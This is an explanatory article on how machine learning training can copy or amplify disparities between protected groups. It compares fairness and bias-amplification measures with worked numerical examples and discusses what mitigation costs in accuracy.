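# How machine learning training can amplify bias, and why bias mitigation must be checked against every protected class

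## What do bias, protected classes and fairness measures mean?

A machine learning model is a rule for making predictions that a computer fits to past examples, called training data. Lenders use such models to score loan applicants, and employers use them to sort job applications. Dataset bias is a statistical link in the training data between the group a person belongs to and the label the model has to predict. When the training data contain a disparity between groups, the model usually reproduces it. Sometimes the disparity is larger in the model's predictions than in the training data, which researchers call bias amplification.

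"Bias" in this sense is a property of numbers, so it can exist without anyone intending to discriminate. This differs from the older statistical meaning, in which an estimate is biased if it misses the true value on average.

### Training minimises an average

Each training example pairs some features $x$ (income, debts, occupation) with a label $y$ (repaid the loan or did not). The model $f_\theta$ turns features into a prediction, and its parameters $\theta$, a set of adjustable numbers, fix which prediction comes out. A loss function $\ell$ puts a price on each mistake, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on example $i$ when the parameters are $\theta$. Training is a search for the parameters with the smallest average loss over all $n$ examples:

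$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \ell_2(\theta) + \cdots + \ell_n(\theta)}{n}$$

The technical name is empirical risk minimisation. Nothing in the formula mentions groups, but anyone can sort the sum by group, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, do in their work on automated marking of school science answers:

$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\hat{R}_g(\theta)$$

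Here $n_g$ is the number of examples from group $g$ and $\hat{R}_g$ is the average loss within that group, so each group's loss is weighted by its share of the examples. The gradient, the direction in which the overall average loss rises fastest, is a sum of the group gradients with the same weights. Each training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

Suppose 900 examples come from group A and 100 from group B. A lopsided rule gets 2% of group A and 32% of group B wrong, for an average error of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%. An even rule gets 6% of each group wrong, for an average of 6%. Training that minimizes average error therefore favors the lopsided rule. A developer who looks only at the overall figure will also prefer it, without seeing how badly it does on group B. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan warn in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of *Fairness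 and Machine Learning*, that a "5% error" statistic can hide terrible performance for a minority.

Unequal weight becomes harmful when the groups need different rules. If the same features pointed to the same label in both groups, extra examples from group A would help group B just as much. The textbook's example is software that looks for fake accounts by their names. An unusual name is suspicious in a culture where most people share a small stock of names, but a popular name is more suspicious in a culture where unique names are common. A rule fitted mostly to the majority culture will then lock out real people from the other.

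### Where a disparity comes from

A gap between groups in a model's predictions can start in the world, in how people collected or labelled the data, or in training. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) divides the sources more finely, into seven, from data collection through to deployment, but these three are enough to tell the causes apart.

The first source of bias is the world that the data describe. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias, and it arises even when the data are perfectly measured and sampled. Their example is word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, derived by computer from large bodies of text. In these, "nurse" and "engineer" are strongly associated with words for women and men respectively, because the text contains the same associations. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025)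 defines historical bias as a dependence on a sensitive characteristic that "in principle" should not exist. Whether a dependence should exist is a moral judgement that cannot be calculated from the data.

Collecting and labelling data can add disparities of their own. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Image classifiers trained on it did worse on pictures from countries such as Pakistan and India. Labels go wrong when they stand in for something nobody can observe directly. In crime prediction, the standard example, developers want to predict who commits crimes, but the records contain arrests, and police patrol some neighbourhoods much more heavily than others. A faulty label is worse than a faulty feature, because training treats the label as the right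 answer.

Finally, training can widen a gap that the data already contain, which Suresh and Guttag call learning bias. They cite methods that compress a model to save memory, and methods that limit how much a model can reveal about individuals in its training data. Both reduce accuracy most on rare kinds of examples.

The remedy depends on which of these is at work. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She retrains it with more records of women who had heart attacks, and its results for women improve. A colleague finds that his hiring model rates women lower, so he also collects more examples of women, but nothing changes. His labels are ratings that people gave to candidates, and if those ratings undervalue women, adding more of them repeats the error.

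The evidence on how much harm scarcity does is mixed. Wang and colleagues studied a California science test for eighth-graders, in which top-mark answers from English language learners made up less than 1% of all answers. They trained a marking model for each of five questions on a deliberately small sample. All five models widened the gap in top marks between English language learners and other students, by 3.4% to 9.0% of the gap in the human marks. The effect was consistent but small, at most 1.6 percentage points. Adding twenty real top-mark answers from learners reduced the widening on four of the five questions, though only barely on one of them, so scarcity looks like part of the cause and probably not all of it.

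Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. They altered the training data in seven datasets but left the test data unchanged. In some runs they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group, and in others they switched a share of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. Removing people did less harm than they had expected from the literature, while bad labels could do far more, especially in combination with features that reveal group membership. These findings may be compatible with the California results. Ceccon and colleagues removed people from the group as a whole, whereas in the California data the rare students were the group members with the *favourable* label, and a model trained on few such students could easily make errors about them.

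Bias can also be amplified more slowly, when a model's predictions affect the data it later receives. The textbook describes a 2016 simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who applied a predictive policing algorithm to police records from Oakland. The algorithm would have targeted Black people for drug policing at about twice the rate of White people, although the two groups used drugs at roughly equal rates. In the simulation, extra patrols led to extra arrests, which were added to the data, and policing grew more concentrated with each round. Training can amplify bias without such a loop, in a single run on a fixed dataset.

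### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race, age or disability, that the law or ethics forbids using as a basis for discrimination. "Protected class" is the legal term for such a characteristic, but people also use it loosely for a group who share one value of it, such as women. The list of protected classes varies by statute. Fairness research usually divides people on each attribute into a privileged group, which tends to get the favourable label, and an unprivileged group. A subgroup consists of people who share a combination of values on two or more attributes, such as Black women.

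A model can still discriminate by race after the race column is deleted, because other features can act as proxies. Proxies are ordinary features that partly reveal a protected attribute. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples. It also distinguishes simple proxies, where one feature is enough, from complex ones, where several features reveal the attribute only in combination.

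In a hypothetical town with two postcodes, most of group A lives in one and most of group B in the other. A bank's loan officers approved 70% of applicants from group A and 30% from group B, whichever postcode they lived in.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 56 of 80 approved | 14 of 20 approved |
| Group B | 6 of 20 approved | 24 of 80 approved |
| Everyone | 62 of 100 approved | 38 of 100 approved |

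The bank now deletes the group column and trains a model to imitate its officers from the postcode alone. Most applicants in the North got a loan and most in the South did not, so the rule with the fewest errors approves everybody in the North and nobody in the South. That rule approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 60 percentage points, compared with 40 for the officers. With the group column left in, the most accurate rule would approve all of group A and none of group B. Deleting the column therefore narrows the model's gap, but group membership still influences its decisions through the postcode.

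Real datasets contain many more clues to a protected attribute than one postcode. *Classification*, a later chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of browsing history. A visit to one website is very weak evidence of whether someone is a woman, but many such clues together allow a fairly accurate guess. If a developer deletes a protected attribute that a model relied on, retraining can produce nearly the same model from the remaining features. Mervič (2023), in *Why Removing Features Isn't Enough*, tested this on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income. The deletion barely changed the predictions for each group, and a simple model could predict a person's sex from the other columns with high accuracy.

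One reason not to delete the proxies too is that they often carry information the decision legitimately needs. For example, the age at which someone started programming correlates with gender, but it also helps indicate how well they program. People also disagree about what counts as a proxy. Ceccon and colleagues train a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other features, and use its success to measure how strong a proxy those features are together. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle how strong is too strong. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, practitioners often grade proxies as low, medium or high without any thresholds that work across demographic groups.

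Deleting the column also removes the information needed to compare groups. Mervič had to put it back after the predictions were made in order to check them.

### Measuring a gap between groups

Fairness research often uses three measures, defined below as in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023). In these definitions, $A=1$ is the privileged group and $A=0$ is the unprivileged group. $Y$ is the true label and $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, with 1 as the favourable value of both.

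Statistical parity difference (SPD) compares selection rates (SR), meaning the share of each group that receives the favourable prediction, $\hat{Y}=1$:

$$\text{SPD} = \text{SR}_{A=0} - \text{SR}_{A=1}$$

Equal opportunity difference (EOD) makes the same comparison only among people whose true label is favourable, $Y=1$. It is a difference in true positive rates (TPR):

$$\text{EOD} = \text{TPR}_{A=0} - \text{TPR}_{A=1}$$

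Average odds difference (AOD) also brings in the false positive rate, the share of people with an unfavourable true label who get the favourable prediction anyway. It averages the two gaps:

$$\text{AOD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\text{FPR}_{A=0} - \text{FPR}_{A=1}) + (\text{TPR}_{A=0} - \text{TPR}_{A=1})\big]$$

Zero means parity on all three measures, and a negative value means the unprivileged group does worse. Many studies, including Chen and colleagues', report only the absolute value.

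Now take a lender with 100 applicants from each group, and suppose it somehow knows who would repay.

| | Would repay | Approved among them | Would default | Approved among them | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged group | 60 | 48 | 40 | 8 | 56 |
| Unprivileged group | 40 | 24 | 60 | 6 | 30 |

The selection rates are 30% and 56%, so SPD = 0.30 − 0.56 = −0.26. Among those who would repay, the lender approves 24 of 40 in the unprivileged group and 48 of 60 in the privileged group, so EOD = 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20.

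The measures can give conflicting results. Suppose the lender improved its model until it approved 80% of good payers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. EOD and AOD would both fall to zero, but the unprivileged group would have 44 approvals against 56, an SPD of −0.12. If $p$ is the share of a group that would repay, the group's selection rate is $p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}$. When $p$ differs between groups but TPR and FPR do not, the selection rates must also differ, unless the model approves good payers and defaulters at the same rate, which would make it useless for telling them apart. Choosing a measure therefore means taking a position on whether the lender may act on the difference in repayment.

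Each measure can also miss unfairness. SPD is zero when a company hires from two groups at equal rates, even if it chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. EOD is calculated from the true labels, so it inherits any faults in them. If a "true" label means only that someone was arrested, equal true positive rates are weak evidence of fairness. AOD can be zero because a gap in true positive rates cancels an opposite gap in false positive rates. All of these measures are also based only on outcomes. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, with totals that look even.

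### Where mitigation can act

Mitigation is any change meant to reduce a disparity, and it can happen at three stages. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for example by giving more weight to some combinations of group and label. In-processing changes the training, typically by adding an unfairness penalty to the average loss. Post-processing changes the trained model's outputs but not the model itself, for example by setting a different approval threshold for each group. Critics object that this openly treats people differently by group.

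## How is amplified bias told apart from copied bias?

Copied bias and amplified bias can look identical in a model's predictions. Suppose a model sorts photographs of people cooking and labels 84% of the cooks as women. Whether training made the imbalance worse depends on the baseline that figure is compared with. Researchers have mainly used two baselines, the training labels and the results that each group would get from a model of its own.

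The 84% is a real result from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which proposed the first measure of bias amplification. The researchers trained a model on imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an activity and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking photographs used for training. When the model predicted the activity and the person together in new photographs, it labelled the cook as a man in only 16% of those it labelled as cooking. Women's share rose from 67% to 84%.

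The measure compares such shares. If $c(o,g)$ is the number of photographs in which a person of gender $g$ does activity $o$, the bias score is

$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

For each activity, Zhao and colleagues took the gender that appeared in more than half of the training photographs and subtracted its score in the training data from its score in the predictions. For cooking, the difference was 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17, or 17 percentage points. The average was 5.0 points over all activities and 7.2 points for activities where one gender already made up more than 70% of the training photographs. Only 46% of the activities showed any amplification. On COCO, a collection of photographs labelled with everyday objects, the average was 3.6 points.

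### A measure with a direction

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found three faults in this measure. The most basic is that it does not account for how many people of each gender are in the dataset. COCO has about 2.5 times as many pictures of men as of women, so men appear in about 71% of all the pictures. They appear in only 56% of the pictures with an oven, so ovens are associated with women. The measure
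 instead classes ovens as male because 56% is more than half. The trained model exaggerated the link between ovens and women, and men's share of the oven pictures fell by 10 points in its predictions. The resulting score was −0.10, which wrongly indicates that the model reduced the bias.

The measure also gives unequal scores to equally harmful mistakes, because it only tracks the share of positive labels that go to the group with more of them. If one group of 50 people has 40 positive labels and another group of 50 has 10, a model that wrongly denies the label to those 10 people scores 40/40 − 40/50 = 0.20. A model that instead wrongly gives the label to the 10 people in the first group who lack it scores 50/60 − 40/50 ≈ 0.03. Both models make ten mistakes and widen the gap between the groups' positive rates from 60 to 80 percentage points.

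The measure's remaining fault is that it merges two kinds of error. Men's share of the keyboard pictures rose from 70% in the COCO labels to 83% in the predictions. The model could have been adding keyboards to pictures of men or mistaking women at keyboards for men. Wang and Russakovsky used the true labels to separate the two errors. The model predicted keyboards in only 0.20% of pictures of men, when the true figure was 0.32%. But in pictures that really contained a keyboard, it predicted a man 78% of the time, when the true figure was 70%, so the problem was in the gender prediction.

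The model predicted men too often across the dataset, in 75.6% of pictures when the true share was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off for predicting a man until the predicted share matched the true one, the average amplification on COCO fell from 0.040 to 0.001. This weakens the original finding, at least on COCO, because nearly all of the average amplification came from a badly placed cut-off.

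Their replacement is called BiasAmp→ and has two versions. One runs from task to attribute and covers errors in predicting a person's group, which developers can usually avoid by not predicting it at all. The version for lending or hiring runs from attribute to task, and covers the effect of a person's group on the predicted label:

$$\text{BiasAmp}_{A\to T} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{a,t}\big[\,y_{at}\Delta_{at} + (1-y_{at})(-\Delta_{at})\,\big]$$

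$$\Delta_{at} = P(\hat{T}_t=1 \mid A_a=1) - P(T_t=1 \mid A_a=1)$$

Here $a$ runs over the groups and $t$ over the labels to predict, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ and $|\mathcal{T}|$ are the number of each. $\Delta_{at}$ is the change in group $a$'s positive rate for label $t$ from the true labels to the predictions. $y_{at}$ is 1 if the group and the label occur together more often than expected by chance, and 0 otherwise. The rate expected by chance is the group's share of all people multiplied by the share of all people who have the label. When $y_{at}$ is 0, the formula flips the sign of $\Delta_{at}$, so a further fall for a group that already has the label less often than expected counts as amplification.

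The comparison with chance corrects the problem with the ovens, and summing over every group corrects the problem of unequal scores. Starting from a person's true group keeps mistakes in identifying that group out of the calculation.

As an example, take two equally large groups. Labels are positive for 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and predictions are positive for 70% and 30%. By chance, 25% of all people would be in group A with a positive label (0.5 × 0.5). The real share is 30%, so group A's switch is 1 and it contributes 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. Group B's share is 20%, so its switch is 0, and its change of 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 becomes +0.10. With two groups and one label,

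$$\text{BiasAmp}_{A\to T} = \frac{0.10 + 0.10}{2 \times 1} = 0.10$$

The gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to 40. With two groups and unbalanced labels, the measure always equals half of that growth because it averages over the groups. In their study of science marking, Wang and colleagues used the same idea but reported the whole growth, which would be 0.20 here. It is also correct to say that the gap doubled. Anyone comparing studies has to check which of these figures each one uses.

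Wang and colleagues also work out which errors cause the growth. A group's positive rate rises by the share of its members the model wrongly upgrades, minus the share it wrongly downgrades. In the example, the model might upgrade 15% of group A and downgrade 5%, while upgrading 5% of group B and downgrading 15%. A model therefore scores zero if it makes no errors or if it makes many that cancel out within each group.

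The score also varies from one training run to the next. Wang and Russakovsky found that runs with different random starting points reached similar accuracy but often quite different amplification. Of the 48 fairness papers they surveyed, 25 gave no error bars. In the science marking, the gap on the question with the most amplification widened by 1.56 points on average over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.26, so someone who trained the model only once could easily have missed it.

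### Comparing one shared model with separate ones

Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, start from a different baseline. Some groups are harder to predict than others, even when the data contain equal numbers of each, so a model may be less accurate for one group without having made anything worse. To find out how much of the gap is unavoidable in this sense, they train a separate model on each group and record the difference in accuracy, $\tilde{d}$. Then they train one model on all the groups together and record the difference again, $d$. The amplification factor is

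$$k = \frac{d}{\tilde{d}}$$

A value above 1 means sharing a model widened the gap. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) uses the same ratio with average error instead of accuracy.

This ratio can disagree completely with the directional measure. Keep the two equal groups, with positive labels for 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and suppose that separate models would get 7% of group A and 11% of group B wrong. Here are two possible shared models:

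| | Positive predictions, A and B | Errors, A and B | Directional measure | Shared-to-separate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% and 30% | 10% and 10% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 60% and 40% | 6% and 16% | 0 | 2.5 |

Model 1 makes all its errors in group A in people's favour and all its errors in group B against them. The gap in selection rates doubles, but the two groups' error rates are equal. Within each group, Model 2 makes as many errors in people's favour as against them, so its selection rates match the labels. But it is wrong about group B far more often, and its error gap of 10 points is 2.5 times the gap with separate models. A lender worried about rejecting more of group B with a model than its loan officers did needs the directional measure. A developer can use the ratio to check whether training everyone together has widened the error gap.

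The same disagreement appears with real data. Bell and Sagun trained a shared model to estimate age from face photographs. Each racial group had the same number of photographs and the same spread of ages, so the data contained no link between race and age to exaggerate. The model still widened nearly every accuracy gap between photographs labelled as Black and those of other groups. Earlier image experiments by Hall and colleagues, which used a label-based definition, had found no amplification when the data contained no such link. Bell and Sagun attribute this to the definition, under which amplification requires an existing bias.

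A shared model can also help the group with worse data. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then corrupted 5% of the labels on red digits and 25% on green ones. Separate models for each colour differed widely in error, but a single model trained on both had nearly equal error on the two colours, because it could learn the shapes from the cleaner red examples.

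The ratio has several weaknesses. It compares gaps, so it can fall because a model serves everyone badly. Bell and Sagun suggest this may be why LeNet, a small, old network, had a ratio of 0.84, while the larger ResNet-18 had 1.19. The ratio also becomes erratic when the separate models differ very little, since the divisor is then close to zero. Subramonian and colleagues ignore the sign of each gap, so their version cannot show whether the disadvantage has passed from one group to the other.

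The shared model trains on more data than either separate model, but this probably did not cause the wider gap in Bell and Sagun's main experiment. The separate models there were more accurate on average despite having less data.

### Balanced data and other trouble for the measures

Balancing a dataset can keep the directional measure from detecting amplification. In *DPA*, Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) imagine a set of cooking photographs with equal numbers of men and women, in which most of the women wear hairnets, most of the men do not, and the hairnets are unlabelled. A model may link hairnets, women and cooking, and create a disparity that was not in the labels.

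Suppose labels are positive for 50% of each group, but the model predicts positive for 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The model has introduced a 20-point gap, yet the score stays at zero. Neither group has the label more often than chance, so both switches are 0, and the contributions of −0.10 and +0.10 cancel.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, had already found such a case with a measure called leakage. They trained a second model to predict a person's gender from a picture's labels, using either the labels the first model predicted or the true labels with enough random errors added to make them equally inaccurate. On imSitu, the second model's accuracy was 56.5% with the noisy true labels and 76.9% with the predicted labels, a difference of 20.5 points. The researchers then removed pictures until each activity had as many men as women. Accuracy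 fell to 53.2%, close to chance, with the noisy true labels, but only to 74.8% with the predicted labels. The difference was now 21.6 points, so balancing the data had not reduced the amplification.

Their explanation is that pictures contain unlabelled content that goes with gender, such as children, who appear more often with women. The size of the effect is less certain. The guessing model received graded scores for the predictions but only yes or no for the true labels. Graded scores carry more information, which may account for some of the 20 points. That would not explain why balancing made no difference, since both versions of the dataset were tested this way.

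Leakage cannot show the direction of the bias, so Tokas and colleagues built a version that does. They measure how well a person's group predicts the true labels ($D$) and the model's predictions ($M$), then calculate $(M-D)/(M+D)$, which lies between −1 and 1. They tested it on 6,156 balanced COCO pictures, hiding more and more of each person so that the model had to infer gender from the surrounding objects. Of the five measures they compared, only theirs correctly tracked the bias as it grew.

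The formula Tokas and colleagues use depends heavily on how biased the dataset already was. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 scores about 0.03, but a rise from 0 to 0.05 scores 1. They argue that adding bias is more worrying when the dataset had none, which is reasonable. But in that case any bias, however slight, gets the maximum score of 1.

Measures can also miss amplification when they average scores or take one feature at a time. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, give an example in which scores of 0.61 on one feature and −0.60 on another average to roughly zero. They also built a dataset in which each feature was balanced between two groups but one pair of features appeared with one group 80% of the time. The trained model raised this to 92%, but measures that take one feature at a time still gave 0.0. Their measure covers combinations of features and uses absolute values,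 so positive and negative scores don't cancel. Tokas and colleagues object that it therefore can't distinguish amplification from reduction.

Measures that compare training labels with predictions on new data also assume that the training data and new data are alike. If they are not, these measures mix the difference between the datasets with the effect of the model. For example, Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, compared a standard model with a corrected one on coloured digits, where the link between colour and digit was far stronger in training than in testing. The measure from *Men Also Do Laundry* gave 14.5 for the standard model and 26.7 for the corrected one, so the correction appeared to do harm. Yet on a test without the colour bias, the corrected model got 74.6% of digits right, compared with 25.5% for the standard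 model.

Dwivedi and colleagues instead compare predictions with true labels in the test data, which gives 1.07 for the standard model and 0.32 for the corrected one. However, their formula gives extra weight to rare features, which have the noisiest counts.

Some researchers define "amplification" more narrowly. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026), a study of a language model for medical notes, uses the term only when differences in the model's predictions run in a different direction from those in the notes. By that standard, the cooking result would be inherited bias, because the labels and the predictions lean in the same direction. Image captions need different tools, and *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) proposes a directional measure for them.

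### Why zero amplification is not fairness

A bank whose officers approved 70% of one group and 30% of another could train a model that approves the same shares, and the model's directional score would be zero. If the officers' decisions were unjust, the model would make equally unjust decisions, and make them faster. The measure treats the labels as correct, which is sensible when they record whether a picture contains a keyboard, but much less so when they record a human judgement or an arrest. The result also depends on whose figures serve as the baseline, which is harder to choose for models that generate text.

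The shared-to-separate ratio has the same limit. A ratio of 1 means only that sharing a model did not change the gap, which may already have been large.

An ordinary fairness measure also cannot replace a measure of amplification. Wang and Russakovsky describe a dataset in which 75% of the women are painting, and a model that is always right about men. The accuracy gap between women and men can be the same whether the model predicts painting for 65% of the women, which weakens the link between women and painting, or for 85%, which strengthens it.

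The clearest evidence that a model's errors can differ between groups without bias being amplified concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Wang and Russakovsky calculated the directional measure for its scores at many cut-offs for "high risk" and found almost no amplification at nearly all of them. At every realistic cut-off, however, the share of people who did not reoffend but were labelled high risk differed greatly between two racial groups.

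*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) found that a model trained on the COMPAS data amplified the racial disparity by 20.58%. This and the previous finding can both be true, despite the apparent contradiction, because they describe different models and use different measures. The study trained a new logistic regression, a simple standard method, because the real COMPAS formula is secret. It measured disparity by the ratio between the groups' rates of favourable outcomes, where 1 means parity. The ratio was 0.4821 in the data and 0.3755 in the predictions, so the distance from parity grew by 20.58%, from 0.518 to 0.625.

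## Why does fitting the data exaggerate its disparities?

The simplest cause of amplification is that a model often has to output yes or no when the data support only a probability. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B have positive labels, and group membership is the only useful information the model has. The most accurate rule labels everyone in group A positive and everyone in group B negative, which is correct for 60% of people. But this rule widens the gap between the groups' positive rates from 20 percentage points in the data to 100 in the predictions.

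The model's probabilities can be exactly right. For example, it might give each member of group A a 60% chance and each member of group B a 40% chance, when no better estimate is possible. A cut-off at 50% then amplifies the difference by turning every 60% into a yes and every 40% into a no.

### Forced choices

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, show how extreme this can get. They imagine a company whose managers hired 51% of male applicants and 49% of female applicants. A model that knows only each applicant's sex, with a cut-off at 50%, hires every man and no women. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the managers' hiring rates for men and women, the model's gap splits into two parts:

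$$1 - 0 = \underbrace{(p_1 - p_0)}_{0.02} + \underbrace{\big[(1 - p_1) - (0 - p_0)\big]}_{0.98}$$

The model inherits 2 points from the managers' decisions, and the cut-off adds the other 98.

A cut-off can also shrink a gap. If 90% of group A and 60% of group B had positive labels, the same rule would label everybody positive and the 30-point gap would disappear. Plecko and Bareinboim point out that probabilities can pass a fairness test that the final decisions fail, so a developer has to check the decisions too.

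Some models don't amplify in this way, because they don't learn the most accurate rule. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) took 50,000 small photographs labelled "animal" or "object" and relabelled 30% of the cats as "object". They then trained a neural network until it fitted every training label. The most accurate rule would still classify every cat as an animal, but the network classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects. It classified most of the other animals correctly.

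The reason is easiest to see in a method that gives each new example the label of the most similar training example. If the method can tell the groups apart, a new member of group A gets the label of an earlier member of group A, and 60% of those labels are positive, so the 20-point gap stays at about 20 points. But accuracy is only 52%, because the method copies chance differences between people. Nakkiran and Bansal proved their result for this method; for neural networks, they conjectured it and supported the conjecture with experiments. Logistic regression usually has too few parameters to fit every label, so it lacks this protection against exaggerating the gap.

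Real models also use more information than a person's group, which limits amplification. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025) derived the limit for calibrated models in *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction*. A model is calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a 70% chance of some label, 70% have it. When such a model assigns everyone their most likely label, the expected growth in any label's share is at most the model's average error, which is the average probability it gives to wrong labels. In group A above, that error is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the share of positive labels grew by 0.40. A model that is always certain and always right has an error of zero, so it can't amplify any label's share.

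Dong and colleagues looked for the effect in a commercial file that estimates the race of American voters. The file labels nearly every voter with their most likely race. In North Carolina, where many voters state their race when they register, the labels gave a count of Black voters 28.2% lower than the voters' own answers did. Faulty probabilities explain 16.3 percentage points of the shortfall, and picking the most likely label explains the other 11.9. Compared with the file's own probabilities, the labels undercounted voters of colour in 48 of the 50 states. In Hawaii, where the largest group is Asian, the labels overcounted Asian voters, as one would expect if the cause is choosing the most likely label and not something particular to White voters.

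Calibration therefore does not prevent amplification on its own. Wang and Russakovsky attribute the near absence of amplification in COMPAS scores to the tool's calibration within each racial group, but the probabilities in the 60/40 example are also perfectly calibrated within each group. A more likely explanation is that COMPAS scores vary a lot within each group, so a cut-off divides both groups instead of separating one from the other. There may also be more amplification than Wang and Russakovsky found. Plecko and Bareinboim separately measured the different routes by which race could affect the outcome, and found that a 50% cut-off widened racial differences in the same data.

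### What it costs to undo a forced choice

The simplest remedy is to keep the probabilities instead of converting each one to a yes or no. Anyone who only needs totals can add them up, so ten people who each have a 60% chance of being positive count as six positives.

If every person must have a label, a developer can choose the labels jointly so that their totals match those implied by the model's probabilities. When two people each have a 50% chance of a label, for example, only one of them gets it. In North Carolina, this method was 84.1% accurate, compared with 84.4% for giving each person their most likely label. Drawing each person's label at random according to the model's probabilities gives the same totals on average but was only 77.6% accurate. Choosing jointly loses little accuracy because it mostly changes the labels of people who were close calls. Random draws also change the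 labels in clearer cases, since someone with a 90% chance of one label gets a different one a tenth of the time.

Joint choice can't correct the probabilities themselves. In North Carolina, it only halved the total error in the groups' shares. It also needs some cases where the two labels are almost equally likely. In the 60/40 example, everyone in group A looks the same, so labelling 60% of them positive means choosing that 60% at random, which lowers accuracy from 60% to 52%.

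Making the groups' rates equal usually reduces accuracy more than restoring the rates in the data. One tool for equalizing rates, the Threshold Optimizer in the open-source fairness library Fairlearn, gives each group its own cut-off so that no gap remains on the chosen fairness measure. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on mitigation methods, reports that this tool often makes a model significantly less accurate.

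*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* gives an example of how large the loss can be, although its method was retraining under a fairness constraint. When the model trained on COMPAS data had to rate Black and non-Black defendants as high risk at almost the same rate, its accuracy fell by 30.93% for Black defendants and 4.51% for non-Black defendants. But the labels were COMPAS's own high and low ratings, so accuracy here measures how often the model agreed with COMPAS, not how well it predicted crime.

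The article also describes an earlier study of American mortgage applications by Leying Zou and Warut Khern-am-nuai, in which a model widened the racial disparity in lenders' decisions by over 13%. Mitigation cut the gap in approval rates from 17.40 points to 1.46, but the rate at which the model approved people whom lenders had refused rose by 362%. The study counts every such approval as an error, though some may correct discriminatory refusals. The true increase in errors could therefore be much smaller than it looks, but the data can't show how much smaller, because nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid.

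Better cut-offs also don't remove amplification that is already in the probabilities. In *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020) measured amplification on the imSitu photographs, both in the model's probabilities and in its final picks. It averaged 3.2 points in the probabilities and 9.7 in the picks. They then adjusted the probabilities just enough to bring the balance of men and women in each activity close to that in the training data. This left 6.7 points in the picks, and accuracy on this difficult task fell from 23.2% to 23.1%. So about two-thirds of the amplification came from making the model pick a single answer, and the rest was already in the probabilities. Jia and colleagues suspected overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training examples, but they left the question open.

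### Many weak features

Too little data can make a model consistently favour one label. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, trace this to weak features, each of which predicts the label only slightly. They measure bias for each class, not each group of people, as the share of examples the model puts in the class minus the share that belong there. If half the photographs in a dataset carry the label "attractive" and the model gives that label to 58%, the bias is 8 percentage points.

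Some of this bias is unavoidable, for the same reason as in the 60/40 example. When two classes look much alike, the best guess is usually the more common one. Leino and colleagues calculate the size of the effect for data in which each feature follows a bell curve within each class and the features are otherwise unrelated. Let $p$ be the share of the more common class, and let $D$ be the distance between the two classes' averages, measured in standard deviations. The bias of the most accurate possible rule is

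$$B = (1-p) - (1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\beta + \tfrac{D}{2}\right) - p\,\Phi\!\left(\beta - \tfrac{D}{2}\right), \qquad \beta = -\frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Take a class that makes up 75% of the data. If the averages are 2 standard deviations apart, the best rule predicts that class about 79% of the time. If they are only half a standard deviation apart, it does so about 99% of the time. Any remedy for this part of the bias must lower accuracy, because the rule is already the most accurate one.

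When the classes are equally common, the formula gives zero, so any bias must come from training. To look for this bias, Leino and colleagues built artificial data with two equally common classes, one strong feature pointing to each class, and many weak features that all pointed to class 1. The best rule gives the weak features small weights, but with few examples, gradient descent (the usual step-by-step method of training) made those weights too large.

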